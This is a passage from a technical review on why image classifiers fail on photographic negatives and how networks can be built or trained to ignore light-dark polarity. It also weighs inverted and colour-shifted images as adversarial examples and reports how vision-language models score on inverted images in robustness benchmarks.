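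They also compared the two functions on regular colour photographs from CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 85.07% with ReLU and 84.47% with EvenPowLin. They tested inversion only on grey images, but in theory the method also works for colour negatives, because inversion changes the sign of all three channels at once.

A network can also work with even functions throughout. *Improving Classification Neural Networks by using Absolute activation function (MNIST/LeNET-5 example)* (2023) reports 99.44% accuracy on regular MNIST digits for a LeNet-5 that uses |z| as every activation function. But MNIST is an easy case, since polarity cannot help tell its digits apart.

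### Input features that inversion cannot change

Bergman changed the input and kept the network the same. When pixel values run from −1 to 1, inverting an image flips the sign of every pixel, so the product of any two pixels stays the same: (−a)(−b) = ab. The example below multiplies each pixel in a row by its right-hand neighbour, and the last pixel by the first.

```
regular      -1  -1   1   1  -1  -1
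negative      1   1  -1  -1   1   1
products      1  -1   1  -1   1   1   (the same for both)
```

The products are −1 where black meets white and 1 elsewhere, so they mark the edges without their polarity.

An image with M pixels has M(M + 1)/2 different products of two pixels, including squares. That is 2,080 for the 8 × 8 digits in Bergman's experiment and 307,720 for an MNIST digit. A network with so many inputs would have far more weights, so Bergman used only 64 products per image, to match the number of pixels. The table gives accuracy on regular digits for a small fully connected network.

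| Input | Without biases | With biases |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Each pixel squared | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Each pixel times its right-hand neighbour | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Each pixel times a randomly chosen pixel | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Accuracy on negatives is the same as on regular digits with any of the three kinds of product, whereas it was almost zero with pixel values.

Squaring did worst because it gives dark and light pixels at the same distance from mid-grey the same value. In an image of pure black and white, every square is 1. A product of two different pixels preserves whether they are on the same side of mid-grey. Bergman included the random pairs because neighbour products also give the network information about which pixels are adjacent. The random pairs did nearly as well, so adjacency information accounts for little of the result.

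Bergman says the neighbour products keep all the information about signs. This is not quite right if each row wraps round onto itself, as the description suggests, because an all-black row and an all-white row would both produce only ones. The loss should matter little for digits, because nearly all their rows begin and end with background. The experiment used tiny grey images and a network with only 15 hidden units, so it does not show how well such products would work for photographs.

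### Combining the outputs for an image and its negative

Another method is to run the network on both versions and add the results. Mattheakis, Protopapas and colleagues (2019), in *Physical Symmetries Embedded in Neural Networks*, did this for functions that have the same value at t and −t. They called the added step a hub layer. Applied to images, it would replace the output hᵢ of each unit in the last hidden layer with

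Hᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) + hᵢ(1 − x)

Inverting the image only swaps the two terms, so the sum stays the same. This works on any pixel scale and with biases in every layer.

The price is a second pass through the network. Bhattacharya, Mattheakis and Protopapas (2021), in *Encoding Involutory Invariances in Neural Networks*, measured 2.1 times the usual computing time for a prediction. They also tried adding the two versions in the first hidden layer, so that later layers run only once:

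σ(w·u + b) + σ(−w·u + b)

In their test this took 2.3 times as long as an ordinary network, but the network had only two hidden layers. In a deep network the extra work would be a small part of the total.

With ReLU and no bias, this sum is |w·u|, so the method becomes an even activation function. With a bias the sum is still even, which removes one of the restrictions on EvenPowLin. The method can fail completely with other activation functions. If σ is tanh and there is no bias, the two terms cancel and the network gives the same output for every image. Bhattacharya and colleagues had this problem with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, whose two terms always add up to 1. For the same reason, a hub layer would not help Bergman's tanh networks without biases, where an image and its negative produce exactly opposite outputs.

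Bhattacharya and colleagues also describe a method that needs only one pass. It uses a fixed rule to choose whether the network receives an image or its negative. On the scale from −1 to 1, their rule amounts to inverting the image if its last pixel is below zero. If that pixel is exactly zero, the rule moves on to the one before it. This should work perfectly on MNIST, where the last pixel is background, so every digit would reach the network with a light background. It is riskier for photographs, because a slight change in a mid-grey last pixel could invert the whole input. The researchers tested their methods on equations and mirrored faces, but not on negatives.

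### Edge detectors for colour photographs

*Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Le and Kayal, 2020) tests a built-in invariance on colour negatives. Le and Kayal first showed that one ordinary filter cannot detect an edge regardless of its colours. They trained a single unit to distinguish 5 × 5 patches containing a diagonal edge from random noise, and after 1,000 training steps its accuracy was 50.2%, no better than guessing. If the unit's response rises for an edge with one arrangement of colours, it falls when the colours are swapped, so no threshold separates both kinds of edge from noise. Three filters followed by a second layer reached 99.9%, so an ordinary network can learn such a detector, though it may not do so.

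Le and Kayal's own detector replaces the first layer. Its output is

Σ αc |w·(pc − mean of pc)| + b

where pc is the patch in colour channel c, w is one set of weights for all three channels, αc is a positive weight for each channel, and the sum runs over the channels. In the negative, pc minus its mean changes sign, and the absolute value removes the change. Subtracting the mean also makes the output independent of the patch's average brightness, so the pixel scale no longer matters. The bias does no harm because the detector adds it after taking the absolute value.

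They tested the detectors with a small VGG network on CIFAR-10 and a version of ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs. Some networks were also trained on colour-shifted images, with hue and saturation changed at random, but none were trained on negatives. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Network | Regular | Negative | Colour-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
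| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 82.8% | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Edge detectors | 77.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour-shift training | 82.3% | 51.3% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 81.1% | 81.1% | 80.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 52.4% | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Edge detectors | 44.1% | 42.5% | 33.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Colour-shift training | 48.6% | 19.7% | 46.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Both | 42.3% | 41.6% | 41.2% |

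The edge detectors removed nearly all of the loss of accuracy on negatives. They helped less with colour shifts, which change the three channels by different amounts instead of reversing them all.

According to the formula, negatives should lose no accuracy. Le and Kayal measured how much inversion changed the detectors' outputs. On CIFAR-10 the change was about one part in ten million, which is too small to explain the fall in accuracy from 77.5% to 76.3%. On Tiny ImageNet it was about 30%. They do not explain either result. Zero padding could contribute to the change on Tiny ImageNet, since the padding stays at zero when the rest of a patch is inverted.

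The detectors reduced regular accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.3 on Tiny ImageNet. With colour-shift training, the reductions were 1.2 and 6.3 points. Le and Kayal suggest that ordinary networks gain some of their accuracy from incidental colours, such as the green around frogs and deer or the blue behind airplanes and ships. They also note that researchers have spent years tuning the later layers of these networks to work with an ordinary first layer.

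Discarding polarity is probably not the main cause of this loss, because the detectors also discard average brightness and most information about hue. With equal channel weights, they respond equally to a red-green edge and a black-yellow edge, since the red and green channels change by the same magnitude in both. EvenPowLin combines the channels before it discards the sign, so it can distinguish these edges, and it lost only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks.

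### Building it in or training on inverted copies

Ordinary CNNs trained on both regular and negative images already do so well on MNIST that a built-in method has almost nothing left to improve. On CIFAR-10, this training lowered the regular accuracy of the Washington group's network by 1.4 points. The regular accuracy of Le and Kayal's best network for negatives was 1.7 points lower than that of their ordinary one.

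Bergman's results with a small network are more favourable to building the invariance in. With biases, training on both polarities gave an accuracy of just under 0.7 on each, against 0.87 with neighbour products. But 15 hidden units may be too few to learn every digit in two versions, and the success of the larger CNNs suggests that the gap would shrink in a larger network.

Bergman also argues against adding inverted copies to the training set. On the scale from −1 to 1, reversing the sign of every first-layer weight has the same effect as inverting every image. If the training set contains both versions of each image, reversing the signs leaves the total loss unchanged, so every good set of weights has an equally good counterpart. For a continuous change such as rotation, equivalent solutions can form a flat valley in which training drifts without improving. Inversion produces only separate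 pairs, so the problem should be much less serious.

The clearest advantage of a built-in method is that it guarantees invariance for every class, including those whose negatives never appear in training, whereas the Washington group's CNN without batch normalization scored 0% on such a class. Training can also leave inconsistencies on individual images. Bhattacharya and colleagues trained a CNN to identify 15 people from 165 photographs, and mirroring the photographs changed the predicted person for 48.9% of the validation images. Adding mirrored copies to the training set reduced this to 31.1%, and a symmetrical first layer reduced it to zero. The experiment used mirror images and a very small dataset, but the guarantee would work the same way for negatives.

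EvenPowLin also guarantees invariance only to exact inversion, not to a grey background or a change of hue. Training can cover many such changes together without changing the network's design, and it can be combined with a built-in method, as Le and Kayal did.

### When polarity matters

The main objection to building in the invariance is that polarity is sometimes informative. Under light from above, a bump is bright at the top and dark at the bottom, while a dent is the reverse, so the negative of one can look just like the other. An exactly invariant classifier must then give both the same label, however it is trained. Kuo makes a similar point with black and white cats.

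Mattheakis and colleagues showed that imposing a symmetry the data lack can increase a network's error. They fitted networks to a cosine curve, which is symmetrical around zero, and then shifted the curve sideways by up to an eighth of a cycle. The network with a hub layer could produce only symmetrical curves, so its error rose above that of an ordinary network as the shift grew.

Shang and colleagues provide evidence on how useful the sign of a filter's response is for ordinary photographs. They replaced ReLU with the absolute value in the early layers of a network trained on ImageNet and compared this with their own method, CReLU, which keeps max(0, z) and max(0, −z) as separate outputs. The table gives error rates on regular images.

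| Layers changed | Absolute value | CReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.81% | 41.81% |
| First 4 | 41.12% | 39.82% |
| First 7 | 42.36% | 39.97% |
| First 9 | 43.33% | 40.15% |

Taking the absolute value in the first four layers did slightly better than ReLU, which also discards information, but taking it in more layers was harmful. Keeping both signs, as CReLU does, was better in every case, and the larger size of the CReLU networks does not fully explain this. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, a CReLU network with half as many weights had an error rate of 36.20%, compared with 37.24% for the absolute value.

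Taking absolute values in the first layer alone is enough to make the network invariant to inversion, but even this discards more than the polarity of the image as a whole. A row of pixels with the values 0, 0.5 and 1 gets steadily brighter, while 0, 0.5 and 0 is a light stripe. The filter (−1, +1) gives 0.5 and 0.5 on the first row and 0.5 and −0.5 on the second, and the absolute value makes these outputs identical. A wider filter, such as (−1, 0, +1), can still distinguish the rows. A hub layer avoids this loss because the network processes the image and its negative separately, with all signs intact, before adding the results.

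One reply to the objection is that only some of a network's channels need to ignore polarity. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) describes such a design for mirror images. Each layer carries some values, a, that stay the same when the image is mirrored, and others, c, that change sign. The activation function σ combines them as follows:

s = σ((a + c)/√2) and t = σ((a − c)/√2)

new a = (s + t)/√2 and new c = (s − t)/√2

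If c changes sign, s and t swap places, so the new a stays the same and the new c changes sign. With ReLU, for example, a = 1 and c = 3 give a new a of 2 and a new c of 2, while changing c to −3 gives 2 and −2.

The same arithmetic would work for negatives. On the scale from −1 to 1, a first layer without biases produces only values of the second kind, so a starts at zero. With ReLU, the new a is |c|/2, an even activation function, and the new c is c/2, which has the same sign as c. The last layer could use only the a values to classify digits, and both kinds to tell a bump from a dent.

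However, a network that uses both kinds is no longer guaranteed to be invariant to inversion. If it were trained only on light digits, its last layer could learn to depend on the c values, and the network could then fail on negatives, as an ordinary network does. The designer would have to decide in advance which classes may use polarity, or include enough training examples of both polarities for the network to learn this.

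## Does the weakness matter for security and for current models?

Negatives are a weak attack on an image classifier because they are easy to notice and to reverse. They are more likely to cause errors when there is no attacker, since dark-mode screens and some X-rays already have light and dark reversed. Models trained on very varied images handle negatives much better than the networks of 2017 did, but nine open models tested in 2026 still scored about ten percentage points lower on one set of questions when the images were negatives.

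### The security argument

In the usual kind of adversarial example, the change must be too small for a person to notice. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ that makes a classifier F give a different label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. In August 2017, Hosseini and colleagues argued that an attacker may not need a small change. If people still recognise the object, it does not matter how different the pixels are. They called such images semantic adversarial examples. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), Hosseini and Poovendran gave the condition as

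Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

where Ω(x) is what a person sees in the image x. This sets no limit on the difference between x and x*.

An attacker can invert the input to a traffic-sign classifier without having access to the network or knowing anything about it. The network that Hosseini and colleagues tested mislabelled about seven in eight inverted traffic-sign images. They suggested that changing an image's colour, size, brightness or orientation might also work as an attack.

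Common defences against small changes do not help against negative images. Some filter out noise, but a negative has no added noise. Others train the network on images with small changes, which are very different from negatives.

The definition is very broad. Hosseini and Poovendran note that it counts any unaltered image the classifier gets wrong as an adversarial example with zero change. It also depends on what people see, which only a test with people can establish. The 2017 paper included such a test for traffic signs, but the 2018 paper only shows sample images.

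### The 2018 colour-shift study

Hosseini and Poovendran wanted a change that looks natural and an attacker can adjust. They considered negatives unsuitable because people find them harder to recognise than recoloured images, and because each image has only one negative, so an attacker has no other negative to try if the network labels it correctly.

Their method describes each colour by its hue (its position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid it is) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). It shifts the hue of every pixel by one random amount and the saturation by another, and leaves the value unchanged. It tries new shifts until the network mislabels the image, up to 1,000 attempts. The first attempt changes only the hue, and later ones allow larger changes in saturation.

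Shifting the hue by half a circle gives the hue-only control described earlier. This method never swaps light and dark, which is the other part of inversion, because it keeps the value fixed.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images before and after the search.

| Network | Regular images | Colour-shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Network trained to resist small changes | 87.3% | 8.4% |
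| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images too | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The 5.7% is not comparable with the accuracies on negatives, because the search allows up to 1,000 attempts to fool the network on each image. The first attempt succeeded on just over 14% of images, so a single random change of hue would leave VGG16 with an accuracy of roughly 80% to 86%, depending on whether the 14% includes images it already mislabelled. MVGG-8, a smaller network, scored only 46.16% on CIFAR-10 negatives. Inversion is probably much more harmful than a typical change of hue, and most of the attack's success comes from repeated attempts.

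The search also has to check the network's prediction after every attempt, so it loses the main advantage of the 2017 attack. An attacker could run the search on a different network and hope that the resulting image also fools the target, but Hosseini and Poovendran did not test this. When they searched for a particular wrong label, they succeeded in 35.4% of cases, which is on average about three of the nine wrong labels per image.

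Training against small changes gave almost no protection, as the second row shows. Training on colour-shifted images worked much better but lowered accuracy on regular images by 3.7 percentage points. Hosseini and Poovendran warn that this network has not necessarily learned what defines each object and is probably still vulnerable to other changes.

A simple defence, which they did not test, is to give the classifier only each pixel's value. Their attack never changes these values, so the classifier would give the same output for every shifted version of an image. However, it could not tell pure yellow, pure blue and white apart, because all three have a value of 1.

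### How realistic is the threat?

An attack with negative images makes most sense when the images are meant for people but must first pass an automatic check, such as a filter for banned pictures. A person checking the images would immediately see that a negative looks wrong. If nobody sees the images, the attacker doesn't need to keep the object recognisable and could use a completely different picture.

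A filter can counter exact inversion by classifying both the image and its negative, and blocking the image if either result is a banned class. This doubles the computing time and may cause false alarms. The filter could instead detect negatives first. Average brightness would be enough to identify them on MNIST. Photographs are harder, but the CIFAR-10 network trained with shifted labels, described earlier, seems to have misjudged whether an image was a negative only about one time in twenty.

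At least one medical system includes such a detector. The pneumonia classifier in Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2021), *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence model for pneumonia from chest radiography*, first uses a small network called Invert Checker to decide whether a chest X-ray is inverted. The checker takes 64 × 64 pixel images and was trained on 1,000 X-rays, half of them inverted. Kwon and colleagues do not report its accuracy separately or describe what happens to an inverted X-ray, but inverting it again would restore the usual version.

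They also trained ten versions of the pneumonia classifier, six of them with inverted copies in the training data. They compared the versions by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random normal one. The six had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.73, while the four trained without inverted copies had AUCs of 0.97, 0.96, 0.63 and 0.31. Because those four varied so widely and the ten versions differed in other ways too, this is not good evidence that inverted copies did harm.

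The threat to road signs is even less convincing. Hosseini and colleagues inverted whole image files, which reverses the sky and trees as well as the sign. To produce a similar image on the road, someone would have to repaint the sign with a cyan border and a black centre, and its surroundings would still look normal. Drivers would notice, and covering or removing the sign would be easier. An attacker who could change the image inside the car's computer could replace it with any picture, so they would not need a negative. This argument is reasoning, not an experimental result, but the fall in accuracy on GTSRB does not by itself show that anyone could attack a car this way.

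### Reversed polarity without an attacker

Many apps have a dark theme, with light text on a dark background. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) tested how changes such as switching to a dark theme affect AI agents that operate apps by clicking and typing. They built six simple apps, including a calendar and a map, and gave seven agents 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list.

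A dark theme lowered the success rate of UI-TARS, an agent that sees only screenshots. With the dark theme, UI-TARS also got stuck repeating actions nearly twice as often as with other versions of the apps. Higher screen resolution usually helped it but caused a significant drop with the dark theme. The other agents did not show the same overall decline, though Qwen2.5-VL sometimes struggled to remove a saved place from the map in the dark theme. Some agents also received a text description of the screen, which may have made the colours less important.

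Ullrich and colleagues suggest that lower contrast could explain the result for UI-TARS. A dark theme is only roughly a negative, because designers choose new colours instead of inverting the old ones. An exact negative of the light theme would preserve the size of every brightness difference, so testing the agents on it would show more clearly whether polarity matters.

X-rays can also come in both polarities, which is why Kwon and colleagues needed a checker. People may even invert them deliberately. In *The diagnostic value of grey-scale inversion technique in chest radiography*, Ledda, Silva and colleagues (2022) studied whether viewing an inverted version as well helps people interpret chest X-rays, using images from 507 patients and eight kinds of abnormality, including lung nodules and rib fractures. A classifier trained on only one polarity could fail on images of the other, even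 though nobody intended to fool it. In these settings developers know which change to expect, so they can detect it or include it in training.

### Vision-language models on negatives

A vision-language model takes an image and a text, such as a question, and answers in words. Its training images are far more varied than those in MNIST or GTSRB and probably show many things both light on dark and dark on light. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open models from four families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on images altered in 49 ways, including inversion.

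The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions sampled from MMBench, which mostly tests visual perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has harder, professional-level questions in many subjects, with ten options each. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on average.

| Change to the image | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Colour removed | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.2 | 0.0 |
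| Mirrored left to right | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Inverted | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Flipped top to bottom | 10.3 | 4.2 |

The nine models averaged 88.2% on regular MMBench images and about 78% on negatives. But they could often answer without the image. When Saxena and colleagues removed the images, accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench and by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Inversion therefore removed about 22% of the accuracy that the images contributed on MMBench and about 12% on MMMU-Pro.

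The two results are therefore less different than they first appear. Saxena and colleagues conclude that perception depends on absolute colour relationships and reasoning does not, but much of the difference arises because MMMU-Pro depends less on images of any kind. If inversion had caused the same 22% loss there, accuracy would have fallen by about 2.6 points instead of 1.4, leaving a difference of about six questions out of 532.

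The average loss on MMMU-Pro also hides some of the effect. Inversion turned 3.7% of answers from right to wrong and 2.4% from wrong to right, so many changes cancelled out. On MMBench, 12.1% went from right to wrong and only 1.7% the other way. (These figures give a net loss of 10.4 points on MMBench and 1.3 on MMMU-Pro, slightly different from the main results.)

Some of the answers marked wrong may correctly describe the negative. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that MMBench includes questions about colour. If the question is about the colour of a red car, a model given the negative should answer "cyan", but the answer in the key is still "red".

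Questions about colour probably do not explain most of the drop. Swapping the colour channels also makes many of the original answers wrong, yet it lowered the score by only 3.2 points, the same as removing colour. Reversing light and dark therefore seems to matter more than changing hue, although swapping channels leaves black, white and grey unchanged and so does not test questions about those. Repeating the test without any questions about colour or brightness would settle this.

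Even solarization, which inverts only the pixels brighter than a chosen threshold, lowered the models' accuracy on MMBench by 5.6 points with a threshold of 200 on the scale from 0 to 255. This is relevant to security because a second inversion cannot undo it. A pixel of 210 becomes 45 and then looks the same as a pixel that was already 45.

These models do much better on negatives than the 2017 networks. A rough comparison uses the earlier correction for chance, but replaces chance with the models' accuracy without images. The nine models then score 0.78 on MMBench, compared with 0.42 to 0.51 for the CIFAR-10 networks and 0.09 for the GTSRB networks. The tasks are very different, though, and a general impression of the image may be enough to answer many MMBench questions. Recent networks with narrower training can still fail badly. In the 2025 comparison with people, networks trained only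 on photographs of faces kept just 25% of their accuracy on blurred negatives.

### Vision-language models on recoloured images

Liang and colleagues tested how well 32 vision-language models handle changes in hue. They took 493 images with questions whose answers do not depend on colour, and made nine recoloured versions of each image by shifting the hue of the whole image or of one part by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A model passed only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine versions.

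| Model | Images passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, reasoning step by step | 73.6% |
| InternVL2.5-78B, the best open model | 86.2% |

A model needs ten correct answers in a row to pass, so a low score does not necessarily mean that recolouring greatly reduced accuracy. If errors were independent, a model that answered 92.6% of the individual questions correctly would pass on only about 46% of images. A model also fails if it gets the original wrong. The large gain from step-by-step reasoning, with the same images and questions, suggests that some of GPT-4o's errors were not failures to see the object. Liang and colleagues think that reasoning makes the model more confident in the right answer.

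A broadly trained model can still rely on colour when colour is usually a good clue. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) describes a test in which CLIP-RN50, an older and fairly small version of CLIP, had to choose among 37 classes from a fruit dataset. Its accuracy was 81.02% on the standard test images and 51.25% on web images of the same classes in unusual colours. It tended to mistake a yellow eggplant for a lemon or something else yellow. The paper attributes the whole difference in accuracy to colour, but the two sets came from different sources, so the images may have differed in other ways too.

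None of these colour tests used negatives. There seem to be no published results on negatives for closed models, or for open models newer than the nine that Saxena and colleagues tested. GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash are now well behind the best models, so their results with changed hues are a poor guide to how current models would do. It is therefore unknown whether the strongest models of late 2026 still lose accuracy on negatives.
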